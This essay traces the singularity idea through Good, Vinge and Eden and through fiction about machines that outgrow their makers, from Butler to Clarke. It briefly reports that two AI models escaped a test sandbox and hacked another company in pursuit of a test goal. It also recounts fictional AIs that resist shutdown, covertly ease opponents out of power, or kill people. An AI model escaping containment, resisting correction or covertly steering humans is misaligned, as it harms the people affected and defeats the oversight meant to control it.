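# The Singularity as a popular story: its origins in science fiction, the "Implacable Other" plot, and fears of AI

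## What the singularity story says, and what it would take to show its influence

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machines exceed human intelligence and people, as they are now, can no longer predict or steer what follows. A superintelligence is far better than the best human minds at nearly every kind of thinking. One route to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, in which a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still, until the improvements are beyond the control of the people who started them. The statistician I. J. Good described this process in 1965, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later popularized the word "singularity". Science fiction writers were telling stories about machines that surpass people long before Good and Vinge, and it is an open question how much of what people now expect of artificial intelligence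 (AI) comes from those stories.

In 2026 several leaders of technology companies declared that the singularity had begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said so on a podcast in July. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes the singularity as the point where AI can improve itself, with progress that people may struggle to control. In August, Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity", as Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the same claim at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October. His speech, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), defines the singularity as science and technology moving so fast that humans can hardly keep up.

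These are different claims. Stripe cited commercial signs of the change, such as a 50% rise in new sign-ups over a year. The Collisons admitted that the term "singularity" is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". According to AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, people who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) no longer use the term much.

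### What the serious accounts share

Amnon Eden, who co-edited a 2013 volume of essays for and against the singularity, tried to find out whether the word has a definite meaning. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), he concludes that all the careful accounts share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity.

Eden uses "superintelligence" to mean minds so far beyond ours that measures like the IQ test no longer work. Acceleration means that some quantity grows at an increasing rate, though writers disagree about whether that quantity is intelligence, computing power per dollar or economic output. Eden borrows the idea of discontinuity from the physics of black holes. Nobody outside a black hole can observe what happens within its event horizon, and nothing that crosses the horizon comes back. The arrival of superintelligence would be a similar boundary in history,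 since people living before it could not foresee life afterward.

The definition earns its keep by ruling things out. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating and that minds greater than ours may come, but he sees no reason to rank that step above earlier rises in complexity. On Eden's terms Chaisson is therefore not predicting a singularity. Stripe's sales figures are evidence of acceleration in one quantity, and they have no bearing on the other two features. Critics can work with the scheme as well. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes an earlier version of it as his target: a quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. (Superintelligence is missing there because Eden and his co-editors had at first thought it too obvious to list.)

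Eden's three features may still make the accounts look more alike than they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted singularity thinking into three schools and found that their core claims support one another while their strong claims mostly conflict. For example, a forecaster who uses a smooth curve to predict both the date of the singularity and what follows it treats the future as foreseeable, while one who believes in the event horizon holds that nothing past the singularity can be foreseen. Eden's three features therefore describe a family of predictions, and saying "I believe in the singularity" does not specify which one.

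Yudkowsky also gives the intelligence explosion a fairly exact form, by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction. In this model, each improvement in a machine's intelligence leads, on average, to *k* further improvements of about the same size. If *k* is below 1, the process dies out. At 0.9, for example, one improvement leads to a total of about ten, including the first. If *k* is above 1, each round is larger than the last. At 1.1, the fiftieth round of descendants contains about 117 improvements, and growth continues until it meets some physical limit. Much of the technical dispute is about whether *k* would stay above 1 as the easy improvements run out.

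Eden also separates accounts in which the superior minds are machines from those in which people amplify their own intelligence with technology. The first kind is often dark, while the second is usually hopeful. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects humans to merge with computers, is among the hopeful. Eden thinks newspapers regularly confuse the two, which would explain how "singularity" came to stand for both the end of humanity and its escape from disease and ageing.

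### The plot

Eden distinguishes all these hypotheses from what he calls the singularity "meme", the version he thinks most people know. It updates the legend of the golem, a clay servant brought to life, into a story in which humanity fights for survival against an army of hostile robots. He blames blockbuster films and television for it. He also complains that critics keep attacking film plots when they mean to attack the hypotheses, and sometimes attribute those plots to writers who had taken care to disown them.

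Eden edited much of this literature, so he is well placed to report what its contributors believed. He is less reliable on what the public believes, because he gives no count or survey to show that people hear "singularity" and think of robots with guns. He was also defending a field against ridicule, which gave him a motive to separate it from the silly version of the story. The field and the fiction are less separate than he would like. Eden himself credits some science fiction with improving our understanding of AI's risks, and Clark told his audience of economists and bankers that the forecast came from "researchers and science fiction authors".

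The popular plot has four parts. Somebody makes a mind, or a machine wakes up without anyone having planned it. The mind surpasses its makers. They find that they cannot bargain with it, and then that ordinary means will not stop it. "Implacable Other" is a descriptive label for a story with all four parts, not an established term of criticism. The closest equivalent is *Implacable Man*, an entry in TV Tropes, an online catalogue of plot devices. The entry covers any pursuer whom the victim cannot outrun, fight off or reason with, and it opens with a speech about the killer robot in *The Terminator* (1984). It also includes Superman and a zombie who trails Scrooge McDuck across the Arctic. Those characters are implacable mostly because their bodies are so hard to stop, whereas the Implacable Other is a mind that anticipates what people will try against it.

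No single summary of the plot contains all of it. A writer in Asia Times describes the awakening and the conflict in the template that *The Terminator* left behind: an AI becomes conscious, forms intentions, rebels and turns machines against humanity. The refusal to bargain comes from a line in the same film, reprinted in Shmoop's *The Terminator Perseverance Quotes*: "It can't be bargained with, it can't be reasoned with." The "Other" appears in GBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015), which describes and then rejects the fear that a superior alien will come from our own midst instead of by spaceship, and will rule us as heartlessly as we have ruled other species.

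The number of films that fit the plot depends on how strictly one applies its four parts. In *WarGames* (1983), a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war, then works out that neither side can win and gives up. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL kills most of the crew, but the surviving astronaut switches it off. Both films have a dangerous machine, but neither has the whole plot. A count of films about dangerous AI will therefore be larger than a count of Implacable Others, and the two counts support different conclusions.

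### Malice and indifference

A malicious AI sets out to harm people, while an indifferent AI harms them as a side effect of pursuing something else. Eden uses this distinction to separate films from the serious hypothesis, and reports that nearly all the serious accounts dismiss the malicious AI and worry about the indifferent one. His examples of indifference come from human conduct. We keep pigs in cramped cages because we like bacon, not because we wish to enslave them. Hunters wiped out the sea mink without setting out to exterminate it, and a road crew will flatten an anthill without a thought. The standard machine example, which Eden takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips and which starts turning the Earth into paperclip factories. Eden adds a case that may be more disturbing, in which a well-meaning machine that has not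 understood what people value might decide that the best thing for us is a permanent supply of hallucinogenic drugs.

A milder form of indifference requires no catastrophe. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a forum essay on historical analogies, argues that once a machine plans and persuades better than people do, human preferences stop mattering because nobody can enforce them. In *Hatred Is Still Attention*, the science fiction writer Toby Weston (2026) suspects that the story of malicious machines survives partly because it flatters us, since machines that hunt us down must think we are important.

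Eden's case has weak points. He argues that a wider gap in intelligence leads to more indifference, but people sometimes spend money saving species far less intelligent than themselves. He also rejects malice, arguing that human emotions will not appear spontaneously in a machine. That was reasonable in 2016, but companies have since trained AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, including writing about villains. A system might learn hostile behaviour from that material rather than develop it spontaneously.

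Either kind of AI can be implacable. The speech in *The Terminator* describes the robot as lacking pity and fear, not as hateful. An indifferent machine might well bargain with people while they still had something it needed. This makes fear of AI hard to interpret. Two people can give a pollster the same worried answer when one is thinking of robot soldiers and the other has read about the paperclip scenario, and a film about robot soldiers is a plausible source for only the first worry.

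Real events have begun to supply material for the story too. In July 2026, days before Altman's remark, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. According to ABC News, OpenAI said the models had identified Hugging Face as a possible source of what they needed to complete the test. If that is right, the break-in was much closer to the anthill example, in which an AI does harm while pursuing some other goal, than to a robot army that sets out to attack people.

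### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say the singularity is "just science fiction" may be making any of three claims, and they often switch between them.

One claim is that the idea of the singularity originated in fiction. *The End Is A.I.*, in Popular Science, suggests that people in power ignore the singularity because they recognise it as science fiction, and the GBH essay says so in almost the same words. Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, makes a broader claim in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Finn writes that AI has always been a science-fictional idea, partly because its builders are copying something that nobody fully understands in humans. Much of the claim about origin can be checked with dates and documents, which can show who published what and who had read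 whom. They cannot show whether the forecast is true, because a forecast that began in fiction can still be right.

It is easy to find examples to support the claim that the plot is common. The popular magazine Mental Floss responded to Altman's announcement within a week with *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity* (2026), and TV Tropes lists dozens of implacable pursuers. But contributors to such lists include only what fits, so the lists cannot show what share of stories follows the plot. Measuring that share requires content analysis, in which researchers choose a set of films or books in advance, define the features to look for, and count the stories that lack them as well as those that have them.

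The most important claim about the plot is that it changes what people believe and do, but writers tend to assert this rather than demonstrate it. Grba (2025), an artist and scholar in Belgrade, states that speculative thinking about AI influences computer science research, drives industry practice and stirs political debate around the world. The Asia Times writer holds that science fiction shapes much of today's discussion of human-level AI more than the realities of machine learning do. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* charges that superintelligence has "colonized our collective imagination". It traces the scenario back to Asimov and HAL, but it also names a rival cause, which is that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. Listening to Altman could frighten someone who had never seen a film about AI.

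Suppose a survey found more fear of AI among people who watch films about rogue machines. The films might have caused the fear, but anxious people might also seek out such films, or remember them better when a pollster asks. Or some third factor might lead people both to watch the films and to fear AI. For example, suppose that half of a group of 1,000 people follow technology news closely. Of these, 80% have seen the films and 60% fear AI; of the rest, 30% have seen them and 20% fear AI. Suppose also that the films have no effect, so that within each half viewers and non-viewers are equally likely to fear AI. Across the whole group, 49% of viewers would still fear AI, compared with 29% of non-viewers.

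If a survey found no difference between people who have seen the films and people who haven't, the films could still have influenced both groups. Nearly everyone knows the outline of *The Terminator*, including people who never watched it, so there may be hardly anyone unexposed to the story to serve as a comparison.

A survey experiment avoids the first difficulty. The researcher randomly assigns people to read or watch different things, so that the groups differ only by chance beforehand, and then compares their answers. But this measures the effect of one more story, usually within the hour, on people who have already read or watched dozens. It also measures an average effect, so it would miss a film that alarmed one president but left a million other viewers unmoved. Evidence of that influence would have to come from diaries, meeting minutes and the recollections of people who were present.

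## Stories of machines that outgrow their makers, 1863 to 1967

The idea that machines could overtake humans is much older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Its writer was Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler asked what creature would succeed humans as ruler of the Earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

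### Butler's evolving machines

According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on mechanisation and evolution in the 19th century, Butler got a copy of *On the Origin of Species* soon after reaching New Zealand and published an anonymous dialogue about it in the same newspaper in late 1862. His letter applies Darwin's theory to machinery. Nature selects which variations survive among animals and plants, but people select among machines by keeping whatever serves them, and the results come much faster. Butler contrasts the simple lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, and concludes that living things have hardly advanced by comparison.

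Butler's machines feel no jealousy, greed or regret, and he expects them to treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs. They will need us to feed them, repair them and build new ones, since they have no reproductive organs. Butler thinks they may eventually acquire some, because machines already help to make machines and people would be delighted to see the process completed. Near the end of the letter, he calls for "war to the death" against every machine. He adds that if anyone objects that this is impossible, the objection proves we are already slaves.

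In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler worked the idea into the history of an imaginary country. His preface to a later edition identifies the letter as the first part of the book he wrote, and he also mentions an enlarged version from 1865. Five hundred years before the narrator arrives, a learned treatise against machinery set off a civil war that, according to the locals, halved the population. The anti-machinists won with the help of new weapons they had invented for the war, then wrecked all the more complicated machines.

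*The Book of Machines Chapter 8*, a forum post, reprints much of the treatise. Its fictional writer fears the "extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are becoming something else, not any existing machine. He supposes that conscious creatures have existed for twenty million years, notes how far machines have come in the last thousand, and asks what they will not become if the world lasts another twenty million. He expects a new kind of mind, "so foreign to man that his experience can give him no help" in imagining it. This idea from 1872 is close to what Eden calls discontinuity.

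Another sage in Butler's Erewhon replies that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies, so a man digging with a spade has gained a longer forearm, not a rival. It is hard to tell how far Butler believed either view. In a preface to the second edition, he denied that he had meant to make Darwin look absurd and hinted that his target was a book that misused analogy. Scholars usually take this to be *The Analogy of Religion*, Bishop Joseph Butler's defence of Christianity. Samuel Butler himself called the argument that machines will become our rivals specious, though people now quote it to present him as a prophet of AI.

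### Dependence and revolt

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people lose control of a machine that has no mind. They live underground, each alone in a room, and the Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. Forster later called the story a reaction to one of H. G. Wells's earlier visions of a well-run technological utopia.

The collapse is slow. Every year each technician knows his own duties better and his neighbour's less, until nobody alive understands the whole Machine. "No one confessed the Machine was out of hand," Forster writes. The bath water begins to stink and the artificial fruit goes mouldy, and people complain, then get used to it. When the beds stop appearing, the repair committee admits that the repairing apparatus itself needs repair, and a famous lecturer urges his audience to wait patiently for its recovery. Later the communications fail, followed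 by the light and the air.

The Machine does use force. Its repair apparatus, a set of long white worms, drags a young man back from the surface and kills a woman who came to help him. The worms also drag in all the loose brushwood and ferns, so they were apparently clearing the area rather than targeting him. For most of the story people could stop the Machine if they wished, but they worship it instead. By the end their problem is that they cannot keep it running.

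The Czech writer Karel Čapek put an open revolt on stage in his 1920 play, which introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. The English translation, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Capek, 1923), needs some caution. *The Phenomenology of Robots* (Kinyon, 1999) points out that it cut Damon, a character central to the play's philosophical themes.

The Robots are labourers made from artificial living matter. Their designer wanted the cheapest possible worker and left out every human quality not needed for work. The factory's manager, Domin, hopes to free mankind from toil and turn it into an aristocracy living on "millions of mechanical slaves". Instead, over about ten years, workmen smash the Robots that have replaced them, other people give the Robots guns to use against the workmen, and governments buy Robots as soldiers. Women stop bearing children. Universities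 petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse and the governments want more Robots for their armies. Eventually the Robots, who outnumber people by at least a thousand to one, issue a manifesto ordering Robots to kill all mankind and return to work immediately.

One of the Robots, Radius, says, "I don't want a master. I want to be master over others." Čapek's characters disagree about where this ambition came from. Dr Gall, the factory's physiologist, confesses that he secretly made some Robots more irritable and more human. Domin's wife, Helena, had asked him to, hoping that Robots with souls would not hate people. The business manager, Busman, calculates that Gall altered about one Robot in a million and concludes that this made no difference. He blames the number of Robots, which he says nobody chose: "It's the demand that controls the output."

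These Robots are not fully implacable, because they need a secret formula to make more of themselves and they wear out within about twenty years. Busman proposes to trade the formula for safe passage, and his colleagues agree. They then learn that Helena burned it that morning, and the Robots never hear the offer. The Robots kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands, and then face extinction.

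Čapek's play gave the robot revolt its standard form, but he came to dislike what the public made of it. In a 1935 newspaper column, published in English as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (Čapek, 1996), he complained about a Moscow film in which mechanical robots trample the world. His own robots were products of chemistry, and he thought a revolt of machines was nonsense. He refused "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that rebellion could awaken in cogwheels, and described the play as a protest against the "mechanical superstition of our times".

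The pattern is a slave revolt. Owners make beings to work for them, and the workers discover that they are stronger and kill their owners. This plot is less common in these early texts than one might expect. In Butler's letter, people become the "patient slaves" who tend the machines, and in Forster's story the only rebel is human.

### Machines that design better machines

Čapek's Robots cannot copy themselves or design anything better, but *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932) describes a line of machines that improves itself. The American writer John W. Campbell sold the story to the magazine *Amazing Stories*. It is set in the 26th century, when machines do all the necessary work and the human population has fallen from nearly ten billion to about two million, who fill their time with games, exploration and science. Then aliens arrive with a ray that kills every living thing but does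 not harm machines.

To find a defence, the machines pool all the sciences in a new brain, F-1, which they finish in a day. Prompted by the musings of a human scientist, Roal, F-1 builds a smaller and better machine, F-2, but wrecks its own generators in the process. F-2 decides that F-1 is not worth repairing and dissolves it. F-2 then builds more machines, including one designed to rule, and finally a being of pure energy. This being demonstrates its power on the aliens' largest ship, and the aliens go home.

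It comes too late for humanity. Roal consoles himself that machines, unlike flesh, do not spend thousands of years on each step of their evolution. Their flesh "overnight leaps ahead to new heights". Campbell, like Butler, draws on evolution, but he is far more cheerful about humans being superseded. Roal calls man a parasite and a makeshift, and thinks man's disappearance is for the best.

Campbell's machines want to help because people designed them to cooperate, with one exception that he covers in a few lines. The first energy being that F-2 creates says, "You, of matter, are inefficient", adds that it can exist quite alone, and fires at F-2. F-2 dodges, destroys the being with a beam from a nearby power plant and tries again. The second energy being is benevolent and says that F-2 nearly destroyed everything. So a 1932 story already contains a self-improving series of machines in which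 one turns on its designer, and the designer survives because it has a more powerful weapon within reach. Campbell treats this as a mishap on the way to success, but a modern reader worried about AI would probably pause over it.

### Servants nobody can dismiss

In the late 1930s Campbell became editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, where he published many of Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Asimov was tired of reading about robots that destroyed their creators. He called the fear behind such stories the Frankenstein complex, after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, and used the phrase in his story "Little Lost Robot" (1947). He argued that people put hilts on knives and insulation on electric wires, so they would build safeguards into robots as well.

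His safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* compares with Jack Williamson's version of the same idea. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two. Williamson's robots take a shorter rule literally: "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm".

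In *With Folded Hands*, a novelette in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction, Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town. He finds that a rival has opened a showroom overnight. The rival's products, small black humanoids, run the business themselves. One of them politely asks Underhill to sign over his property in exchange for its services. When he says he would rather keep his business, it replies, "You have no choice, really." Another humanoid serves him at the drugstore, and another pulls him over for running a stop light. It says that driving is too dangerous for human beings, and that police will be unnecessary once everyone is fully supervised.

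The humanoids surpass people because they share one mind, a great brain on the distant planet Wing IV that never sleeps or forgets. Nobody can turn them away, because a person who refuses protection might come to harm. Troynovant recounts that anyone who stays unhappy about this gets brain surgery that removes the impulse to rebel and the memory of rebelling. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, invented the humanoids. He made their directive impossible for anyone to change, including himself, so that nobody could misuse them. His attack on the central brain fails, and surgeons remove the memory. Kirkus Reviews, in its notice of the book edition, *The Humanoids*, describes the robots as enforcing their directive gently, impartially and "implacably".

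Williamson had the atomic bomb in mind. He worried that inventions made "with the best intentions might have disastrous consequences in the long run", as quoted by Inventaire, an online book catalogue. His story is also the best reply to Asimov's point about hilts and insulation, because the safeguard causes the damage. The fault lies in the clause about inaction, since a robot that must prevent all harm has a reason to interfere with everything anyone does.

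Three years later, Asimov imagined nearly the same outcome but approved of it. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four Machines plan the economies of the world's four regions. Nobody can check their work, because mathematicians designed them in ten steps, using the brain built at each step to help design a more complicated one. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, notices small failures, such as a surplus of steel and a canal behind schedule, and suspects that people who oppose the Machines are disobeying their instructions.

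The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells Byerley that the Machines have already allowed for the disobedience. They have widened the First Law from human beings to humanity as a whole. Because losing them would harm humanity, they protect themselves first, by arranging minor setbacks that ease their opponents out of influential jobs. Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces it did not understand.

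Susan Calvin's answer is good as far as it goes, but war and climate don't anticipate how people will respond to them. Asimov's Machines do, and they won't tell anyone where they are steering humanity. Nobody in either story can overrule the machines. In replacing the robot that murders its maker, Asimov had written another story about losing control. His Machines let people keep their jobs and their belief that they are in charge, while Williamson's humanoids take away both, which probably accounts for much of the difference in how the two endings feel.

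### Weapons, and a network that wakes up

Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, which first appeared in the magazine *If* in January 1963, are automatic warships that roam the galaxy under orders to destroy all life. The race that built them to win a war is long dead, and so is its enemy. The ships repair and reproduce themselves, and they base some of their tactics on the random decay of radioactive atoms so that nobody can predict them. They neither hate people nor want to rule them, and they make deals with human collaborators when it is useful. A clever opponent can still beat a single Berserker. In the first story, the enemy's ray disables a pilot's mind, but he survives because he has taught his pet to play a simple board game by drawing coloured beads from boxes, which convinces the Berserker that he can still think. Saberhagen seems to have drawn on Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific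 American* the year before, which described a machine made of matchboxes that learned a game in this way.

In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the Cold War leads the United States, Russia and China each to build an underground computer to run a war too complicated for people. One of them, AM, becomes conscious, links itself to the others (as the machines do in D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, published the year before) and kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures for 109 years. AM, the most purely malicious machine in this history, hates its makers because they gave it a mind and nothing to do with it except wage war. Neither weapons nor pleas affect AM. The narrator can put his companions beyond its reach only by killing them, and AM then turns him into a creature that cannot kill itself.

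In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", published in *Playboy* in the mid-1960s, a mind emerges from the world's telephone network without anyone inventing it. At 0150 GMT on 1 December 1975, just after satellites have joined all the telephone exchanges into one system, every telephone in the world rings. A group of engineers come to suspect that the system now has more switches than a brain has nerve cells, that it has become conscious, and that the ringing was its first cry. Like a baby, it wants to be fed, in its case with electricity, and to play. Accidents multiply, and by the time the engineers think of shutting down the satellites, it is too late.

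Clarke's story has a reputation as one of the earliest about a network that wakes by itself. Fredric Brown's one-page story "Answer" (1954) is an obvious challenger. Engineers connect the computers of ninety-six billion planets into a single machine and ask it whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies, and a bolt of lightning kills the man who lunges for the switch and welds the switch shut. Brown's story had a planet-spanning network and a machine that nobody can turn off a decade before Clarke's. But the network in Clarke's story becomes a mind without anyone meaning to build one, whereas Brown's engineers set out to build a super-calculator and switch it on at a ceremony.

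In Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), a manufacturing quirk gives one networked home computer a will of its own, and it starts helpfully answering any question from anybody, including how to get away with murder. This story is harder to distinguish from Clarke's because the awakening is accidental and there is a network, but the mind belongs to a single machine, and the narrator solves the problem by unplugging it. It is therefore fair to call Clarke's story "among the earliest" if that refers to stories in which the network itself becomes the mind and nobody planned it. Calling it the first would require a search through thousands of forgotten magazine stories.

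### What the texts can prove

Only some of these machines are Implacable Others. Williamson's humanoids and Ellison's AM clearly are. Brown's and Clarke's networks probably are too, though both stories end before anyone tries to bargain.

By 1967, most of the ideas behind the later singularity story had been published. Butler had described rapid machine progress and a mind humans could not imagine, and Campbell had described a machine that builds a better machine. Loss of control took more forms than most people now remember, from slow decay in Forster to discreet management by machines in Asimov. Campbell and Clarke gave dates, but only as settings for their stories. Neither writer calculated a year from a measured trend and asked readers to expect the event then.

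These works also lacked a general argument. Butler came nearest, since he extrapolated from a rate of change, but in his account people do the improving, and a better machine doesn't make the next improvement come sooner. Campbell's story does have a loop in which better machines speed up further improvement, but it happens once, in an emergency, with human help. Nobody in the story claims that any machine clever enough to design machines would have to set off the same process. I. J. Good made that claim in a 1965 essay.

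Publication dates show who published an idea first, unless someone finds an earlier text. A resemblance between two stories does not prove influence, because two writers can arrive at the same idea separately. The best evidence of influence is an author's own statement, such as Butler's preface, which ties *Erewhon* to his letter in The Press. A borrowed name is nearly as strong evidence. Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) mentions a "Butlerian Jihad", an ancient crusade that ended in a ban on thinking machines, and Sci Phi Journal traces the name to Samuel Butler. Asimov and Williamson wrote for Campbell, an editor who had imagined self-improving machines himself, but this does not show that either of them took the idea from him.

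This history does not show how the stories affected their readers. Čapek warned his audience about the worship of machinery, but by his own account they came away wanting more robots. Even a reader who cites a book may not have been much influenced by it. In a talk of about 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing said we should expect machines to take control eventually, in the way Butler describes in *Erewhon*. Turing had clearly read Butler, but he also gave reasons of his own, including that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He might well have reached the same conclusion if Butler had never written about machines.

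## How the singularity got its name and its argument, 1958 to 2005

In May 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his friend John von Neumann, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever-faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading toward "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. For example, 1/*x* has no value when *x* is zero, and grows without limit as *x* shrinks toward zero. An essential singularity is a worse breakdown, because the function near it does not settle toward any value, not even infinity. Both men knew the technical meaning, but Ulam did not say whether they had it in mind.

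Ulam's sentence is about technology in general and does not mention thinking machines. But Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* credits von Neumann as the first to imagine such machines quickly building better versions of themselves. Vinge, who quoted Ulam in 1993, thought von Neumann was talking about ordinary progress.

### Good's argument and its sources

I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, and the two men used to talk about intelligent machines. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates an early version of Good's argument about such machines to 1959. In a fuller version, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more,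 but a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and science would then develop explosively.

Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He imagined an American machine and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and deciding to merge, which he called a possible route to world government. Four years after Good wrote this, D. F. Jones made a similar merger the central horror of *Colossus*.

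Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compressed the argument into a paragraph that people have quoted ever since. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
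4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on AI risk, Barrat complains that people who quote Good's paragraph usually leave out this condition.

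The four steps do not show that anyone will build the first machine, so Good relied on a guess about cost for that part of the argument. He thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

There is also a gap between the third step and the fourth, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reconstructs the argument in *The Singularity* and closes this gap by pointing out that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. If that machine can design something better than anything people can design, it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor if a more intelligent machine is always a better designer.

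This still leaves out the size of the improvements. If each gain is half the size of the one before, every machine is cleverer than its maker, as Good said, but the process dies out, like Yudkowsky's chain reaction when *k* is below 1. Yudkowsky later treated this as the central problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which examines how fast a mind grows when it keeps using its intelligence to improve itself.

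Good knew that science fiction writers had already made his point. His famous paragraph ends with two sentences that most quotations omit, though flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints them. In them, he found it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction" and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. Chalmers names Campbell's "The Last Evolution" as a forerunner, but there is no evidence that Good had read it.

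When a former student asked him in 1996 how he came to write the paper, Good gave a different source. According to Barrat, he said the idea grew out of his interest in artificial neural networks, which imitate the way brain cells strengthen their connections. IBM had asked him in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early network that learned to recognise simple patterns. Good's memory may have been imperfect after 30 years, but the 1965 paper supports his account. Most of its summary is about the brain, and Good predicts that the first ultraintelligent machine will probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He knew and respected the fictional version, but he seems to have reached his own through engineering.

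Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a biographical note that he wrote in 1998, and that his former assistant later gave to Barrat, Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". By then he thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

### Vinge and the wall

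Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and had been publishing science fiction since 1965. "Bookworm, Run!", which Campbell published in *Analog* in 1966, is about a chimpanzee with a direct link between its brain and a computer. Vinge also proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence. Lifeboat Foundation's *Author Vernor Vinge* repeats Campbell's reply: "Sorry — you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told this anecdote in a collection of his stories, and the wording may have changed over the years to fit his later career.

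Campbell's objection concerns the craft of fiction. A novelist can give a character a faster spaceship than any that exists, but not a better idea than the novelist can think of. A writer can partly get round this by spending a month on a plan that the character makes in a second, but that only works for a mind that is merely fast. Vinge later called such a mind weakly superhuman, and he doubted that a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever produce a human insight. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours as ours differs from the dog's, and extra time would not help a novelist write its thoughts.

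In his novella "True Names" (1981), Vinge avoided the problem by making his machine slow. Hackers meet in a shared virtual world, where a figure called the Mailman communicates only by text and takes a long time to answer. The Mailman turns out to be a security program that a government agency abandoned and accidentally left running. It has been growing ever since, but it still cannot imitate a person in real time. Two of the hackers defeat it by seizing much of the world's computing power, which briefly makes them superhuman. The story has a rogue AI but not an Implacable Other, because amplified humans can stop it.

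Vinge said he began using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, according to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*. The dictionary's earliest printed example is his column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular science magazine. Vinge predicted in the column that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then become as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He said this already troubled science fiction writers, because anyone who wanted to set a believable story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

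*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) takes another approach. Its characters have spent long periods inside "bobbles", sealed spheres in which time stops, and emerge to find that the rest of humanity vanished in the 23rd century. They disagree about whether it died in a war, fell to an alien attack or passed through a singularity. The novel never settles the matter, and its characters, like Vinge, can view the event only from before or after it.

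By 1993 Vinge was describing "an opaque wall across the future" that science fiction writers could not see past. They used to place superhuman beings millions of years away, too far off to interfere with their plots. Once they took computers seriously, the wall seemed so close that even an empire of a few planets lay beyond it.

This is a convincing account of why novels are hard to write, but it is weaker as a claim about the future, because a storyteller needs particular thoughts and conversations, while a forecaster may need only broad tendencies. The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both raised versions of this objection in 1998. Bostrom pointed out that if nothing beyond the wall were predictable, nobody would have any reason to steer toward one outcome rather than another. In his reply, Vinge kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable but conceded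 that he had no "killer argument" for it. He retreated to the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be less understandable than past progress.

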